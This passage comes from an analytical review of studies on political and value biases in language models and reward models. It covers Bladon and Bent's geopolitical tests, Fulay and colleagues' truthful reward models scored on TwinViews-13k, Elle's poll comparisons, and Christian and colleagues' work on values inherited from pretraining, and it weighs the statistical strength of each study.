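Much preference data now involves no human rater. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against a list of written principles, and its choices become the preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that language models increasingly replace human evaluators as judges. A political lean can then come from the principles or from the judge. Pofcher and colleagues also tested Llama 3 and Mistral as labellers, and both matched Democrats better than Republicans by 3 to 4 points, much like GPT-4o mini. A developer who uses such a judge could pass its lean on to a new model. The judge's own lean could in turn come from human raters or from pretraining.

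### A shift in post-training with no raters in view

Because post-training includes all these influences, finding a preference there does not show that raters caused it. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), a study of geopolitical preferences, illustrates the problem. The study gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The main results come from 31 scenarios in which the models usually favoured the same country under both questions.

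In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. The Western models shifted away from China, which is not the same as favouring the developer's own country. The French model Mistral still sided against France when asked in English.

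The pattern across companies is also weaker than "six of seven" sounds. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight, although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Two of the six are doubtful, because Mistral's base model almost never gave a usable answer and GLM's supposed base model may already have had some post-training. Without them, the count is four of five.

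Bladon and Bent compared finished models and did not observe any raters, despite the study's title. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of SFT, RLHF, safety training and data selection. They also cannot tell a deliberate policy from a side effect of training for something else. The chat models from the four Chinese companies ranged from mildly against China to strongly in favour of it, so the developer's nationality cannot be the whole explanation. Bladon and Bent propose repeating the test on models like OLMo, whose developers release a version from each stage of training. That could show whether the shift comes from the example answers or from the preference data. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would also have to vary the raters while keeping the instructions and candidate answers the same.

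## Reward models trained on preferences and on factual truth

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested the raters' influence by training reward models without rater preferences. Ordinary preference data rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness all at once, so a reward model trained on it doesn't show which of them produces a political lean. The team instead trained for truthfulness alone, using true and false statements about subjects such as planets, apes and film actors. Nearly all of these models still scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones.

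### TwinViews and three public reward models

To measure the lean, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. They told it to keep the two similar in style and length so that they would differ in little except their politics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports requiring paid family leave by law, and the right-leaning one supports leaving the decision to employers. The resulting dataset, TwinViews-13k, has 13,855 pairs. A reward model's lean is the difference between its average scores for the left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

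The team began with three public reward models trained on preference data: UltraRM, one from the RAFT project and one from OpenAssistant. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the lean was stronger in larger models. But three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in their data and training methods.

Fulay and colleagues conclude that reward-model training could cause at least part of the left lean in chatbots. This doesn't mean that human raters cause it. UltraRM was trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, so some of UltraRM's lean may come from GPT-4.

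### Reward models trained on facts

For the truthful reward models, the team used four datasets and paired true statements with false ones.

| Dataset | Content | A true statement | A false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Facts from Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt cannot take part in sport |
| SciQ | Science questions | Velocity is the slope of a position-time graph | Trajectory is the slope of a position-time graph |
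| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | You will see your reflection | You will summon Bloody Mary |
| Generated facts | 4,000 simple statements by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

The reward models started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each combination of model size and dataset had five training runs, each on a different 80% of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

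These 12 results share three base models and one set of political statements, so they are not independent evidence. The paper also doesn't report the models' accuracy on the held-out 20% of the data, so it is unclear how well the models learned to tell true from false.

The team tested two possible explanations for the left lean. The first was that the fact datasets contained political content, so the team searched them for political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found very little. The team removed this content before training the models that produced the results above, so explicit politics in the training data is an unlikely cause.

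The other possibility was that false statements and right-leaning statements happen to share words, such as "no" and "not". To check, the team trained a much simpler model on each dataset, using only single words and sequences of two or three words. On the generated facts, its lean resembled that of the Pythia models, so wording may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

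### The lean by topic

The team also ran a regression to see which topics produced the lean. It gave a coefficient for each of 15 topics and a "main effect" of −0.516 for the public models and −0.050 for the truthful ones. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements score higher.

The main effect looks like an average, but it is almost certainly the lean on one topic that the table leaves out. An average over all the topics would have a much smaller standard error than the figure for any one topic, and the main effect's standard error is only a little smaller than the others. The missing topic may be abortion, since statistical software usually drops the first category in alphabetical order and the list starts with animal rights. On this reading, the lean on any other topic is its own coefficient plus the main effect:

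| Topic | Public models, right minus left | Truthful models, right minus left |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Omitted topic | −0.52 | −0.05 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation is the only topic on which both kinds of model scored right-leaning statements higher. The public models' difference of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could easily be noise. The truthful models' difference of 0.03 is smaller but more precise, with a standard error of about 0.01. The truthful models also scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty and, slightly, on education, higher education and healthcare.

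Averaged over the 16 topics, the truthful models' lean is only about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a 51:49 preference for the left-leaning statement under the Bradley-Terry formula. But reinforcement learning could make this lean noticeable. If the reward has a weight of 10 relative to the penalty for drifting from the base model, a model that started out neutral would in theory end up giving the left-leaning answer 60% of the time.

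Both kinds of model lean left on 11 of the 16 topics. But if ordinary preference data produced the lean by rewarding truthfulness, both kinds should also lean most strongly on the same topics, and they mostly don't. The correlation between their leans across the 16 topics is only about 0.16. The public models were built on different language models, which could account for some of the mismatch, but the low correlation is still a reason to doubt that the lean of the truthful models explains the lean of ordinary ones.

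### Why training on facts might produce a left lean

The truthful models' lean on climate change is evidence against the explanation that they lean left because left-leaning statements are true more often. Many TwinViews statements are about what ought to happen and so are neither true nor false, but some contain factual claims, such as that clean energy creates jobs. If the lean came from the truth of such claims, climate change should be among the topics with the strongest lean, because the scientific evidence there is so one-sided. But the models' lean on climate is less than a third of their lean on labor unions. This evidence is not conclusive, because the climate statements may be mostly about policy and small models may not have learned the science.

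The left-leaning and right-leaning statements in TwinViews may also be unevenly matched. When Gemma, a small Google model, classified them, it gave left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative. The team found that the outliers were often conservative ideas in liberal language, such as a statement about parents' freedom to choose an early education that matches their values. This would probably make the measured lean too small, but GPT-3.5 could also have written better arguments for the left, which would make the measured lean too large. Fulay and colleagues say they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style.

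A difference in tone could have the same effect. Many false statements in FEVER deny or restrict something, such as the claims that a sprinter is "incapable" of sport or that a film has "only ever" had women actresses. Many right-leaning statements in TwinViews also oppose or restrict something, such as abortion, regulation or spending on public transport. A language model could learn that denials tend to be false and then give lower scores to any statement that opposes something. The test with short word sequences would catch shared words but not a shared tone.

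A preference for statements that support something over statements that oppose it would fit the two most extreme topics for the truthful models. Right-leaning statements did best on the death penalty, which the right tends to support, and left-leaning ones did best on labor unions, which the left tends to support. The minimum wage fits less well, because the left usually wants to raise it but the models show almost no lean on it. Researchers could test the idea with statements in which the left and the right oppose things equally often.

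Pretraining could also explain the lean. Pythia was trained on the Pile, one of the collections in which Ceron and colleagues counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. If factual and left-leaning writing share features in the Pile, a reward model that learns to favour one may also favour the other. Larger models would presumably learn such associations better, which would explain why they usually lean further left.

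Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed that associations of this kind can change a model's politics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative country fan. On a large set of Pew poll questions, the original model's answers were slightly closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' (a difference of 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). After the music training, they were closer to Republicans' answers by 0.058.

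The study also tested more directly whether accurate text moves a model left. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on scientifically accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, then had GPT-4.1 rate its answers to 400 other prompts from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The average rating fell from 0.582 to 0.550, a small shift to the right. This may be a shift towards neutral answers, because training on economics answers written to be balanced moved the model in the same direction.

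But a reward model learns from the contrast between true and false, so the better comparison is with a model trained on false text. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma on pseudoscientific answers to the same questions, its average hardly changed (0.592). Accurate text therefore left the model slightly further right than false text did. A forced-choice version of the test gave the opposite result. All the food-trained models moved right, but the pseudoscientific one moved furthest, from 39% left-leaning choices to 27%. These results conflict and come from a single chat model, so they don't settle whether rigorous text is linked to the left.

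A last possibility is that fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's political scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports on four chat models fine-tuned on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. The scores shifted significantly in most cases, about as often with neutral text as with political text. Mistral's scores changed with all eight datasets.

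This explanation works less well for reward models. To build one, developers add a scoring layer with random starting values. If they flipped the sign of those values and swapped the winner and loser in every pair, training would produce the same scores with the opposite sign. Fine-tuning a reward model therefore has no political direction of its own. If the lean is consistently to the left, the true statements must in some way resemble left-leaning statements more than the false ones do.

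The exception is a lean that comes from the random starting values. Training on the generated facts took only about 13 updates (1,600 pairs in batches of 128), so part of such a lean could remain afterwards. If every run started from different values, these leans would mostly cancel out. If all runs of a given model size started from the same values, there would be only three independent draws, one per size, and all three would favour the left one time in eight. Fulay and colleagues don't specify which they did.

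### Reward models and opinion polls

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) seems to contradict the finding of a left lean. It compared seven public reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 Pew poll questions. The seven included UltraRM and a smaller version of the OpenAssistant model that Fulay and colleagues tested. The models were closest to Southerners with less formal education, and groups with more extreme political views ranked lower in similarity.

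The method may be partly responsible. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and turned the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which gives each answer a share proportional to exp(score). If the scores are close together, the percentages are nearly equal, and the reward model will look most like whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, even if the model has no lean.

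Suppose a question has four answers in order, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a reward model gives each 25%. One group splits 70, 20, 7 and 3%, and another splits 40, 30, 20 and 10%. On the study's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the first group scores 0.64 and the second 0.83. People with strong ideologies probably cluster at one end more often than others, so an even split would put them near the bottom of the ranking. It would also put less-educated Southerners near the top if their answers are more spread out than average.

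Elle didn't test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the results if some models' distributions were far from flat. On a second dataset, the models' similarity to all respondents taken together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, so their distributions were not all alike. Comparing each group with a perfectly even distribution would show how much of the ranking comes from flatness alone.

The result for less-educated Southerners also varies across models. The seven models ranked income groups (a rank correlation of 0.91) and political parties (0.83) in similar orders, but their rankings by education (0.42) and region (0.45) were much less alike. Even a perfectly reliable ranking would not contradict the TwinViews result, because a reward model can score left-leaning statements slightly higher and still spread its percentages across poll answers in a way that resembles a group with mixed views.

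### What a reward model inherits from its language model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a reward model's values can come from the language model it was built on. The researchers started with ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love".

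The difference held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher when asked for good things, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities the underlying language models gave to these words, both before and after post-training. Among the post-trained models, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model and generally grew with model size.

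The team then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data made the gap smaller, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

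There was still a clear gap between two models from other researchers, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it could also preserve that model's values.

Fulay and colleagues trained their truthful reward models on much less data, only 1,600 pairs per run for the generated facts, so there was less to overwrite what Pythia had already learned. These data did not cover politics, so the models' scores on political statements may well come largely from pretraining.

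But Christian and colleagues did not measure left and right. They did compare the models on five moral values, of which psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and loyalty, authority and sanctity with conservatives. In answers about good things, Llama-based models ranked words for fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Both groups combine liberal and conservative values, so the results don't translate easily into left and right. The study shows that reward models inherit values, but not that they inherit a left lean.

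Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia models, so their results cannot separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of starting with Pythia. Researchers could test this directly by training truthful reward models on several base models with different pretraining text and comparing their scores on TwinViews.
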